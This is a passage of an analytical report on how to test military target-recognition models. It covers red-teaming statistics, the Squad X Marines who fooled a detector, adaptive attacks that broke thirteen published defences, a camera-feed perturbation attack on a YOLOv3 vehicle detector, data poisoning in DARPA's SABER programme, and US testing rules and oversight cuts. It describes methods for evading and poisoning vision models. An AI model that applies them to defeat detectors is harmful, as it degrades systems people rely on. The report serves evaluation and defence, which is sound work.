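An adversary breaks exchangeability by choosing vehicles and disguises that produce high scores. If a new paint scheme lowers the model's probability for a T-72 to 5%, the tank's score is 0.95, which is above the limit of 0.8 in the earlier example, so the set leaves out the right class. If every T-72 carries the paint, coverage for T-72s is zero. The set may contain only "truck", which an operator would probably read as a confident answer.

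Weighting fails here for the same reasons that reweighting test results fails in the previous section. For example, a disguise that is missing from the calibration images has no score to weight, even if it is common in the field.

Online conformal methods, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover, guarantee that the share of errors approaches a target over a long enough period, even if an adversary chooses the images. They enlarge their prediction sets after each error and shrink them slightly after each success. But the errors can come all at once, for instance on the day of an attack, and the method needs the correct answer after each prediction. An army learns the correct answer mostly for objects that it strikes or inspects, so the corrections would seldom include vehicles that its model missed.

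## What does red-teaming show about the failure rate?

Red-teaming, in which a team plays the adversary and searches for failures, can show that a model's worst-case failure rate is high, but not that it is low. If the team finds a net that hides four out of five trucks from a drone, any adversary with that net can do at least as well. If the team doesn't find such a net, one may still exist.

Let A be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and r(a) the miss rate under attack a. The worst-case miss rate is the highest r(a) in A. A team that tries m of these attacks learns that

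worst-case miss rate ≥ max(r(a₁), …, r(aₘ))

Trying another attack can only raise this lower limit or leave it unchanged. To get an upper limit, the team would have to try every attack in A or prove something about the untried ones, as certified defences do for small patches.

A perfect score on 299 vehicles puts an upper limit on the average miss rate only because testers draw the vehicles at random. A red team chooses its attacks, so 299 failed attacks don't provide that limit. Suppose an adversary can choose among 10,000 paint patterns, and exactly one hides a truck. A red team that tries 1,000 patterns at random has a 90% chance of failing to find it, and an opponent who does find it can paint the whole fleet that way.

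If a red team searches for a serious weakness in a model and finds none, that is some evidence that the model doesn't have one. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that it does. If the team would find such a weakness 80% of the time, a failed search lowers the probability from 50% to 17%. If the team would find it 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. The organisers could estimate the team's skill by planting a weakness, for instance by training a copy of the model to ignore vehicles with a certain mark, but natural weaknesses may be harder to find.

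A model's miss rate under normal conditions is a lower limit on its worst-case miss rate with an adversary present, because the adversary can always do nothing. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, therefore slightly overstates its case when it argues that testing a model only under normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves with an adversary present.

### Eight Marines and a robot

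The best-known military example comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme that gave infantry squads sensors and autonomous systems. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, based on an account by Phil Root, a senior DARPA official. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot to provide training data for a model that detects people. On the seventh day, any Marine who could touch the robot undetected would win.

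HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reports that the robot stood in the middle of a roundabout. Two Marines somersaulted towards it for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another walked behind a stripped fir tree. Root said, "Eight Marines — not a single one got detected." Neither article describes how the other three avoided detection.

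If the eight approaches were independent trials, the model's miss rate for Marines using such methods was above 69%, at 95% confidence. But the Marines in each pair shared a disguise. Counting each pair once leaves at most six trials and a lower limit of 61%. This is still high, and the Marines evaded the model without its code, special equipment or more than a day of trying. They had spent six days in front of the robot beforehand, however, which an enemy might not be able to do.

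The exercise didn't measure how well the model worked in general. Neither article reports how often it detected Marines who walked up normally that day, so some of the misses might have happened without any disguise. The articles also don't give a false-alarm rate or compare the model with a human sentry, who would probably have noticed Marines giggling inside a box. The story reached the public as an anecdote told to an author, without a test report.

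Scharre attributes the result to distribution shift, since the model had learned to recognize people walking and the Marines weren't walking. He also told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. A detector trained on a wider range of postures might well spot a somersaulting Marine, but the Marines could then look for other ways to evade it.

### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

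Research on image classifiers shows that tests of a defence can be misleading if they leave out adaptive attacks, which are designed around that particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no developers of new defences tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

Some early defences worked by making gradients useless. For example, a defence might clean up each image with a step that has no usable gradient, so that an attacker can't calculate which pixels to change. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues introduced a way around this. The attacker runs the real defence on the image, but calculates the gradient as if the cleaning step were a similar, smoother one. If the step only removes noise, the attacker can often calculate the gradient as if the step did nothing.

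Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. They broke all thirteen, and most were no better than an ordinary model. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The developers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

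One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then make the output jump, which hides the gradient without making the answers more reliable. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only a model's scores or final answers sometimes succeed when gradients are hard to use.

Attackers also beat defences meant to detect manipulated images. They pick an ordinary image of another class and alter the attacked image until the two have matching features inside the network, so the detector does not flag it. The same approach could work against the open-set methods described earlier, which also compare features.

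Tramèr and colleagues chose these thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the results don't show what share of all defences would fail. They also had full knowledge of each model and altered image files directly. But the results are a good reason to distrust a defence that only its own developers have attacked. That applies to the uncertified patch defences that Zheng and colleagues compared, and to some extent to PBCAT, whose developers adapted their attacks to each model but used no outside team.

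One recent lower limit on the failure rate for military vehicles is close to total failure. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf attacked a YOLOv3 detector trained on video of nine military and civilian vehicles. Each attack laid one faint pattern over every frame, changing no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. A pattern computed only on vehicles 1,500 metres away cut the detector's mAP at other distances, from 1,000 to 4,500 metres, by a median of more than 95%. A pattern computed on two of the vehicles did the same for the other seven.

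Distance did not protect the detector here, unlike in the trials with printed patches, because the attacker adds the pattern after the camera has taken the image. This requires both the model's weights and access to the camera feed. Van Lier and colleagues call this a worst case and consider it unlikely, given the security around military systems. The result is weak evidence of what an enemy could do with paint alone.

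### How to run the search

A red-team result is hard to interpret unless the organisers write down the threat model first. For a detector of supply trucks, the threat model might allow the team paint, nets and two hours of work per truck. The organisers should also use teams with different levels of access to the model. One team might know only which trucks the drones attacked, another might have a captured drone, and a third might have the model's weights. Comparing their results would show how much more often the detector would fail if the model leaked. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes such a comparison for its current red-teaming programme.

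The budget should limit time, money and queries (images the team may submit to the model). An attack that takes 10,000 queries needs about eight minutes on a captured model that processes 20 images a second. Without the captured model, the same attack might need 10,000 passes by an enemy drone. A report that a team found no attack means little if readers don't know whether the team searched for two days or six months.

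The team can find candidates with little effort using digital attacks, but it then has to build the best ones and test them outdoors at several distances, in different light and from different angles. Each trial also needs the same truck in plain paint and in an ordinary bold design for comparison. If the model has a defence, the team should design attacks against that defence, and do so again after each repair.

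The team must then test its best attack again on new trials. Suppose a model misses 10% of trucks whatever their paint, and a team tries 100 useless patterns on ten trucks each. There is a 72% chance that at least one pattern will appear to hide four or more of its ten trucks, and reporting that score would exaggerate the worst case. If a team's best pattern hides nine of ten trucks in new trials, however, the team can be 95% confident that the model misses more than 61% of trucks with that pattern in those conditions.

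A new team should repeat the search, because people who built or have already attacked a model tend to share assumptions about where it is weak. Tramèr and colleagues found flaws that the developers and the conference reviewers had missed. The organisers should also fix a stopping rule in advance, such as 60 working days for each team, and publish every attempt. Otherwise, a developer could end the search after a week without finding a failure and call the model robust. A stopping rule allows a fair comparison between two models that faced the same effort, although a search that finds no failures still doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate.

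Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no one could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. AI agents can now read a defence's code and run experiments on it, so they could probably do much of this work. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models used in driving, robotics and drones, already has an agent that studies each scene and chooses the attack's goal. Automating the search for attacks would let a red team try more of them, but an adversary could use the same tools.

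### What the findings can estimate

Random trials can estimate how many kinds of failure a team has yet to see. Suppose testers show a model 200 randomly chosen vehicles and sort the misses by cause. Six causes turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial shows a new type of failure is

f₁ / n = 6 / 200 = 3%

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of trials.

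To see why this works, let pᵢ be the chance that a trial shows failure type i. The chance of seeing that type exactly once in n trials is n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is exactly the chance that a trial shows a type of failure absent from n − 1 earlier trials. With 200 trials, the difference between n − 1 and n hardly matters.

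The 3% is the estimated chance of a new type of miss, not the model's overall miss rate. If the testers also saw 40 misses caused by bushes, the overall miss rate in the test was 46 in 200, or 23%, but the estimated chance of a new type is still 3%. If the six single misses were the only ones, the overall miss rate was also 3%. By this estimate, nearly every future miss would then have a new cause, and the testers would have barely begun to list the model's weaknesses.

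The true value can also be higher than the estimate. The estimate would be zero if every observed type had appeared at least twice, but a failure that occurs in 1% of trials has a 13% chance of never appearing in 200 trials. The betting method from the section on finite tests gives an upper limit, but both methods assume that trials come from the conditions of use.

An adversary who searches for failures violates that assumption. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 random trials adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a failure on the next trial, but a truck crew that discovers how to cause the failure can do so every time. Even an adversary who searches at random, with a 3% chance of finding a new type of failure on each try, would have a 95% chance of finding one within 100 tries.

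A red team also can't apply the formula to its own attacks, because the result would depend on how the team chose to work. A team that used its best attack 200 times would have no types seen once, for an estimate of 0%, while a team that succeeded once with each of 200 different attacks would get 100%.

Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses and the other finds eight, of which four are the same. The second team found 40% of the weaknesses that the first team found, so if it found 40% of all weaknesses, there are about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, which leaves six. But both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the remaining weaknesses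 are.

### GARD's tools

DARPA has run two programmes on attacks of this kind. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), was mainly about defences. DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected models only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD was meant to produce defences against broad classes of attack and better ways to test those defences.

DARPA's *GARD* lists four public products. Armory is a platform for repeatable tests of defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences. APRICOT is a set of images for studying how well physical patches work against object detectors. The fourth is a collection of "test dummies", which are sample defences, built on common ideas, for researchers to practise attacking.

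Armory lets researchers "pit their defenses against known attacks" (DARPA, 2021) and change the scenario to check that the results hold. This helps them reject bad defences quickly, but a defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against an attack designed to defeat it, as the thirteen defences did.

Neither DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) nor DARPA's page on its GARD programme gives a failure rate for a defended military model. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024, when it was due to wind down, and nothing for 2025.

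### SABER's exercises

The current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a model red team and a process that the US military can reuse. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. SABER is meant to find out which attacks work in the field.

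Its solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes laboratory results as an upper bound on how effective attacks are. This is compatible with the lower-bound logic above because the two statements concern different adversaries. The attack by van Lier and colleagues establishes a lower limit on the worst case for an adversary with the weights and the camera feed. An adversary without them would probably do less damage, but a laboratory result is not a strict upper limit on what a real enemy could do, because the researchers may have missed a better attack.

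SABER's red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance and has to obtain any access itself. It may combine physical objects, computed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the surroundings, sensors and data links. The solicitation gives the example of an attacker who corrupts the stored images used for retraining, so that the model does badly in one environment but still performs well on test ranges, where testing would not reveal the problem.

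The plan has two exercises of nine months, each with four week-long experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make autonomous drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing techniques and sets a baseline. DARPA then scores the red team by

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

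P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance when it is not attacked. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights θ add up to one. The score should rise 10% above the baseline by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth.

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) calls the inverse of this score a "proxy measure" of operational security risk. The hypothetical attacks in the table show that the proxy is loose. All three weights are equal.

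| Attack | P | T | C | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| Same damage, but faster and cheaper | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| Far more damage, but slow and expensive | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.43 |

The faster, cheaper attack meets the 40% target even though it degrades the system's performance no more than the baseline attack. The slow attack removes 90% of the system's performance but scores no better than the baseline. The score makes sense for judging a red team, which should find attacks an enemy could afford. It doesn't help set an upper limit on failures, and even as a lower limit it is less informative than P alone. P measures speed or mission success, so it can't show how many objects the recognition model missed.

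SABER is still under way, and DARPA has not published results from its ground-vehicle or drone exercises. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates BAE Systems' contract to 1 February 2026. If the 24-month schedule began with that contract, the ground-vehicle exercise should last until February 2027 and the drone exercise until November 2027. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin, and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as still "largely unknown".

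## What do operational tests add, and are they being carried out?

In an operational test, typical operators use the complete system, with its own sensor and computer, under realistic conditions. This can reveal failures that tests on stored images cannot, such as operators approving decoys or troops hiding when they hear a drone. US rules require operational tests for AI-enabled weapons but set no maximum failure rate. The Pentagon office that oversees the tests lost about three-quarters of its civilian posts in 2025 and has regained only a few. In July 2026 it removed the public links to its annual reports, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn how well weapons did in testing.

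### From a model to a system

A model test starts with images that have already been captured. In the field, a sensor has to capture the image and a person often has to act on the result, and the system can miss a target at either step. Suppose a model finds 90% of the vehicles in its test images. The drone's route and camera bring 80% of the vehicles in an area into view about as clearly as in those images, and operators confirm 85% of the model's correct reports in time. The whole system then finds 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 61%, of the vehicles.

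The drone's computer can also affect performance. Developers often compress a model to fit a drone's small processor, for example by storing its weights less precisely, so the deployed model may give different answers from the one they tested. It may also run more slowly there. At five frames a second, a truck that crosses a gap in the trees in a tenth of a second may not appear in any frame the model processes.

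Operators can remove false alarms, but only if they check the reports carefully. In the earlier example with 60 decoys, the model reported 18 real vehicles and 30 decoys, a precision of 38%. An operator who approves 16 of the vehicles and 6 of the decoys raises precision to 73%. An operator who has come to trust the model and approves 17 vehicles and 27 decoys raises it only to 39%. A test on images alone gives the same score in both cases. Neither operator can recover the two vehicles that the model never reported unless they are also watching the video.

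Tests on stored images also leave out the enemy's reactions to the system. Troops who hear a drone can drive under trees, cover a warm engine or switch on the heater in a decoy. An operational test can include an opposing force that tries to fool the system, as the Marines did when they approached DARPA's robot. The result still covers only the methods the opposing force thought of, for the reasons given in the section on red-teaming.

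### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its testing rules cover autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Testing must provide sufficient confidence that both kinds work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

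The directive's definition of failure includes errors caused by decoys, spoofing, jamming and other enemy countermeasures, so a programme can't dismiss an error because the enemy caused it. Some evaluators of recognition models, by contrast, excuse a model for missing targets under camouflage netting.

However, the directive focuses mainly on unintended engagements, such as a strike on a civilian truck. It defines minimising failure as reducing these engagements "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It gives no number for "acceptable" and no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it makes one of the Pentagon's under secretaries responsible for overseeing how those thresholds are set.

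Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, environment, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A new kind of camouflage could therefore trigger a review, though officials have to judge whether the change is big enough. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent, which may be when an enemy is changing its methods fastest.

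The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a system on new input data, which matters because of the retraining delays described earlier.

The rules don't cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. A recognition model on a reconnaissance drone could fall outside them even if an artillery crew fires at whatever the model reports. CSIS notes that treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system would require a new definition.

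On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing high-security AI systems.

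### Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, turns these general aims into test procedures. It distinguishes four data sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both measure the model in the same way. The testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, and use it to judge operational performance.

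The independent test set must represent operations realistically, include out-of-distribution samples (examples unlike the training data), and share no examples with the other three sets. The ban on shared examples alone would not prevent the problem with MSTAR, where different images show the same vehicles in the same places. The requirement for out-of-distribution samples helps, provided that testers choose samples that differ in ways that matter, such as new vehicles on new ground under new covers.

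Two other rules allow a weak test. The independent set may consist entirely of synthetic images, in which case a good score applies only to synthetic vehicles. The set also draws on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, which may leave out a disguise that an enemy is keeping in reserve. But the manual calls for the set to grow over time, so testers can add new disguises once they have examples.

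Testers must define what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests two kinds of measure: how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test data contain the same combinations of features as the operating environment. A test set with trucks under nets in woodland and plain trucks in towns would do badly on the second measure if the operating environment also had trucks under nets in towns.

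Live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do, must include attacks on the model, such as evasion, where an adversary tries to make the model err, and data poisoning, where an adversary corrupts the data used to train or test it. The manual also covers the parts of the system that a model test leaves out. Testers must consider the effects of compressing a model for different hardware, and find out whether users can interpret its behaviour, including when it leaves its expected operating envelope, and whether they notice unexpected events. The overconfident Air Force recogniser described earlier would probably do badly on the last two points.

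The manual sets no maximum failure rate. Each programme must report measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but sets its own requirements. A single limit for every use would make little sense, since far more false alarms are acceptable from a model that picks out images for an analyst than from one that guides a missile by itself. But the manual doesn't require programmes to show, at a stated confidence level, that the failure rate is below their chosen limit. A model could meet its target recall in a test on a few dozen vehicles and still have a true miss rate much higher than the one measured.

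The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Most of the detectors in the earlier sections are trained this way. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature, so it probably wouldn't cover a vision-language model that writes its answers as text, even if the model did the same job as a detector.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon still applies the manual in full. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense told the office that issued the manual to eliminate functions that the law does not require, and much of the manual is Pentagon policy that is more detailed than the law.

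### Covering 1,024 combinations in 16 runs

The manual's recommended methods include combinatorial testing, which checks how a system's inputs interact. Testing every combination in the earlier example, with five factors at four settings each, takes 1,024 runs. But many faults depend on only one or two settings, such as fog alone or a net in fog, and testers can look for these with far fewer runs.

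Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of settings, and each run can test only one of those pairs. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 16 runs, and the plan below uses exactly 16.

| Run | Camera angle | Distance | Weather | Background | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15° | 250 m | Clear | Field | None |
| 2 | 15° | 500 m | Rain | Wood | Stripes |
| 3 | 15° | 1 km | Fog | Town | Net |
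| 4 | 15° | 2 km | Snow | Road | Branches |
| 5 | 30° | 250 m | Rain | Road | Net |
| 6 | 30° | 500 m | Clear | Town | Branches |
| 7 | 30° | 1 km | Snow | Wood | None |
| 8 | 30° | 2 km | Fog | Field | Stripes |
| 9 | 45° | 250 m | Fog | Wood | Branches |
| 10 | 45° | 500 m | Snow | Field | Net |
| 11 | 45° | 1 km | Clear | Road | Stripes |
| 12 | 45° | 2 km | Rain | Town | None |
| 13 | 60° | 250 m | Snow | Town | Stripes |
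| 14 | 60° | 500 m | Fog | Road | None |
| 15 | 60° | 1 km | Rain | Field | Branches |
| 16 | 60° | 2 km | Clear | Wood | Net |

Five factors with four settings each make ten pairs of factors and 160 pairs of settings. Each run covers ten pairs of settings, and the 16 runs cover every pair exactly once. Mathematicians call such a plan an orthogonal array.

The plan is also balanced, which makes causes easier to separate. Fog appears in four runs, once at each distance, once against each background and so on, and the same is true of clear weather. A comparison of the two is therefore not distorted by, say, all the foggy runs being at long range.

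The plan can miss faults that depend on three settings, because its 16 runs cover only 160 of the 640 possible three-setting combinations. The one run with a net in fog, for example, has a camera angle of 15 degrees. A model that fails on nets in fog only when the camera points down at 60 degrees would pass every run. Covering every combination of three settings takes 64 runs, and covering every combination of four takes 256.

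Coverage is also weak evidence of how often the model fails. If the model misses half of all vehicles under nets in fog, it still has an even chance of passing run 3. It could pass all 16 runs and fail on the other 1,008 combinations, a failure rate of 98% across all 1,024. Even if testers drew 16 vehicles independently at random and the model missed none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 17%. The combinations in a coverage plan are not a random sample of what the system will meet, because testers choose them to differ from one another.

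A sensible approach is to use the plan to find weak spots and then measure them. If run 3 fails, testers can add runs with and without the net, and with and without fog, to find the cause. They can then test many different vehicles under the worst conditions to estimate or bound the miss rate there. Testers can't use the plan to learn about a fifth kind of cover that nobody listed.

### Combining live, recorded and simulated tests

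Live trials use real vehicles, weather and crews, but they are expensive and slow. Recorded images are cheap to reuse, but they don't show what a drone would have seen if it had turned for a closer look. A simulator can generate that view and thousands of others, though its scenes may not look or behave like real ones.

The manual calls for a mix of what the Pentagon terms live, virtual and constructive testing. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment. In a constructive test, the people are simulated too. Linking these to a live system lets testers explore far more conditions and study dangerous failures safely. Test plans must record which data are real and which are synthetic.

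Testers must also validate the simulator, which means checking that it represents the system and its surroundings accurately enough for the purpose. One way is to run a random selection of cases live, then recreate each one in the simulator. Matching the total number of misses is not enough. In the made-up example below, the system misses 20 of 100 vehicles in live trials and also misses 20 in each simulator.

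| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles missed both live and in simulation | 16 | 5 |
| Missed live only | 4 | 15 |
| Missed in simulation only | 4 | 15 |

Simulator A usually reproduces the misses from the live trials. Simulator B matches them little better than chance, which would give about four shared misses between two sets of 20 among 100 vehicles.

If a simulator passes this check, testers can use it to improve the estimate from live trials:

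estimated miss rate = simulated miss rate + mean (live − simulated)

The simulated miss rate comes from a very large number of cases, and the correction comes from the 100 cases run both ways, counting a miss as 1 and a detection as 0. Because the average difference is zero here, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about √(d/n), where d is the share of pairs that disagree and n is the number of pairs.

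The live trials alone would have a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Using simulator A, for which d is 8%, lowers it to 2.8 points, as much as doubling the number of live trials would. Using simulator B, for which d is 30%, raises it to 5.5 points, which is worse than using no simulator.

The correction is reliable only for the kinds of cases that testers also ran live, but the manual recommends simulation partly for rare and dangerous conditions, where live results are scarcest. An enemy's new camouflage is an even harder case, because testers may have no example to model. Testing on a poor simulation could be as harmful as training on one was at TNO.

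### Retesting after an update

A test result applies to one version of a model. Manual 5000.101 therefore requires programmes to decide in advance which changes will trigger new tests after fielding. Test plans must explain when and how often developers retrain the model, including any training during the test. Testers must also support timely detection of data drift (a change in the data the system receives) and ways to return to an earlier version if the new one causes trouble.

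Detecting a shift does not show how much accuracy has fallen, and good decoys may not register as a shift at all.

An update can improve a model's overall score and still make it worse under some conditions. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 1,000 vehicles in a stored test set and the new version misses 70. The new version might have fixed 70 misses and introduced 40 others. If those 40 are among the 50 test vehicles under nets, the new version misses at least 80% of the vehicles under nets, up from at most 20%, even though the overall miss rate fell from 10% to 7%. Testers should therefore compare the two versions case by case and report each condition separately.

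Directive 3000.09 has a narrower rule for changes made after initial operational testing. Testers must check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features and must test any new operating state. A model's ability to find vehicles under nets may not count as a safety feature, so lower recall could get less attention than a new risk of hitting the wrong target.

Retesting adds to the retraining delay because the old model stays in use until testing ends. Automated tests on stored images can probably catch many faults within hours, and the manual tells testers to automate as much as possible. Testers could then focus live trials on major changes, such as a new sensor or permission to attack without an operator's approval.

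### UK and NATO rules

The UK Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024, a month before the US manual took effect. The directive applies to AI across the ministry, makes named senior officers responsible for its use, and requires teams to assess and manage risks throughout a system's life. The US manual is more specific about test data, particularly the independent test set.

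NATO's guidance is more general. Its 2021 principles of responsible use call for testing AI within well-defined uses throughout its life, in almost the same words as the US principle of reliability. Its revised 2024 AI strategy also calls for shared testing and evaluation arrangements across the alliance. Neither the British nor the NATO guidance sets a maximum failure rate for recognition models. An army that receives a model from an ally would still need to ask which vehicles, sensors and countermeasures the ally's tests had covered.

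### Who checks the tests?

The US military services run most operational tests themselves. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, approves the test plans of major programmes and reports independently on the results. Cutting this office therefore weakens the main outside check on whether the tests were realistic, though it doesn't stop the tests.

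Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of May 2025 cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the number had risen to 45 by that September. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

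*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows that the recovery was uneven. The land warfare unit fell from 19 posts to 4 and had 5 in January 2026, while the cyber unit fell from 10 to 5 and was back up to 9.

The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left oversight for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing, cancellation or merger. But staff told GAO they had been given more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. One gap in expertise was electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and deception that a recognition system would face.

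Fast-track programmes may get even less scrutiny. Defense News reports that only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one such route were on the oversight list in February 2026. Staff feared the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. So far, this is evidence of risk, but GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the office missed because of the cuts.

Hegseth said that the reorganisation removed redundant work and estimated that it would save $300 million a year. He later defended a broader drive for speed by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This argument has some force for recognition models, because a slow test leaves troops with a model that the enemy already knows how to fool. But it is a better argument for speeding up tests than for cutting testers, because fielding a model without knowing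 how it handles decoys shifts the risk from the purchasing office to the troops.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in a letter that the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Pentagon had also missed a deadline to report to Congress on their effects. In December 2025, GAO had made 13 recommendations for modernising weapons testing, such as involving testers earlier and making more use of digital twins (simulated copies of particular systems). The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five, but according to the letter it had not carried out any of them by August 2026.

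Oversight of military AI in general is also understaffed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) counts 378 uses of AI across the Pentagon, and automatic target recognition was among those it examined. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that in February the responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage.

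GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. The sample is small, and those three systems may not include a recognition model. But without monitoring, nobody will know when a deployed model needs retesting.

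On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. 24 Канал, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports a concern that enemies could use AI to exploit the data.

That concern is reasonable in principle. An enemy who read that a drone's recognition model fails on vehicles under nets in fog would know how to hide its own vehicles, and AI could help it find such weaknesses across thousands of pages. But the removed reports were unclassified versions that the Pentagon had already cleared for release, and it can keep the most sensitive findings in classified ones. POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal laws requiring an unclassified report and public access to it. On 17 August,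 anyone who had the files' addresses could still open them on the Pentagon's website, and POGO has since published links to them.
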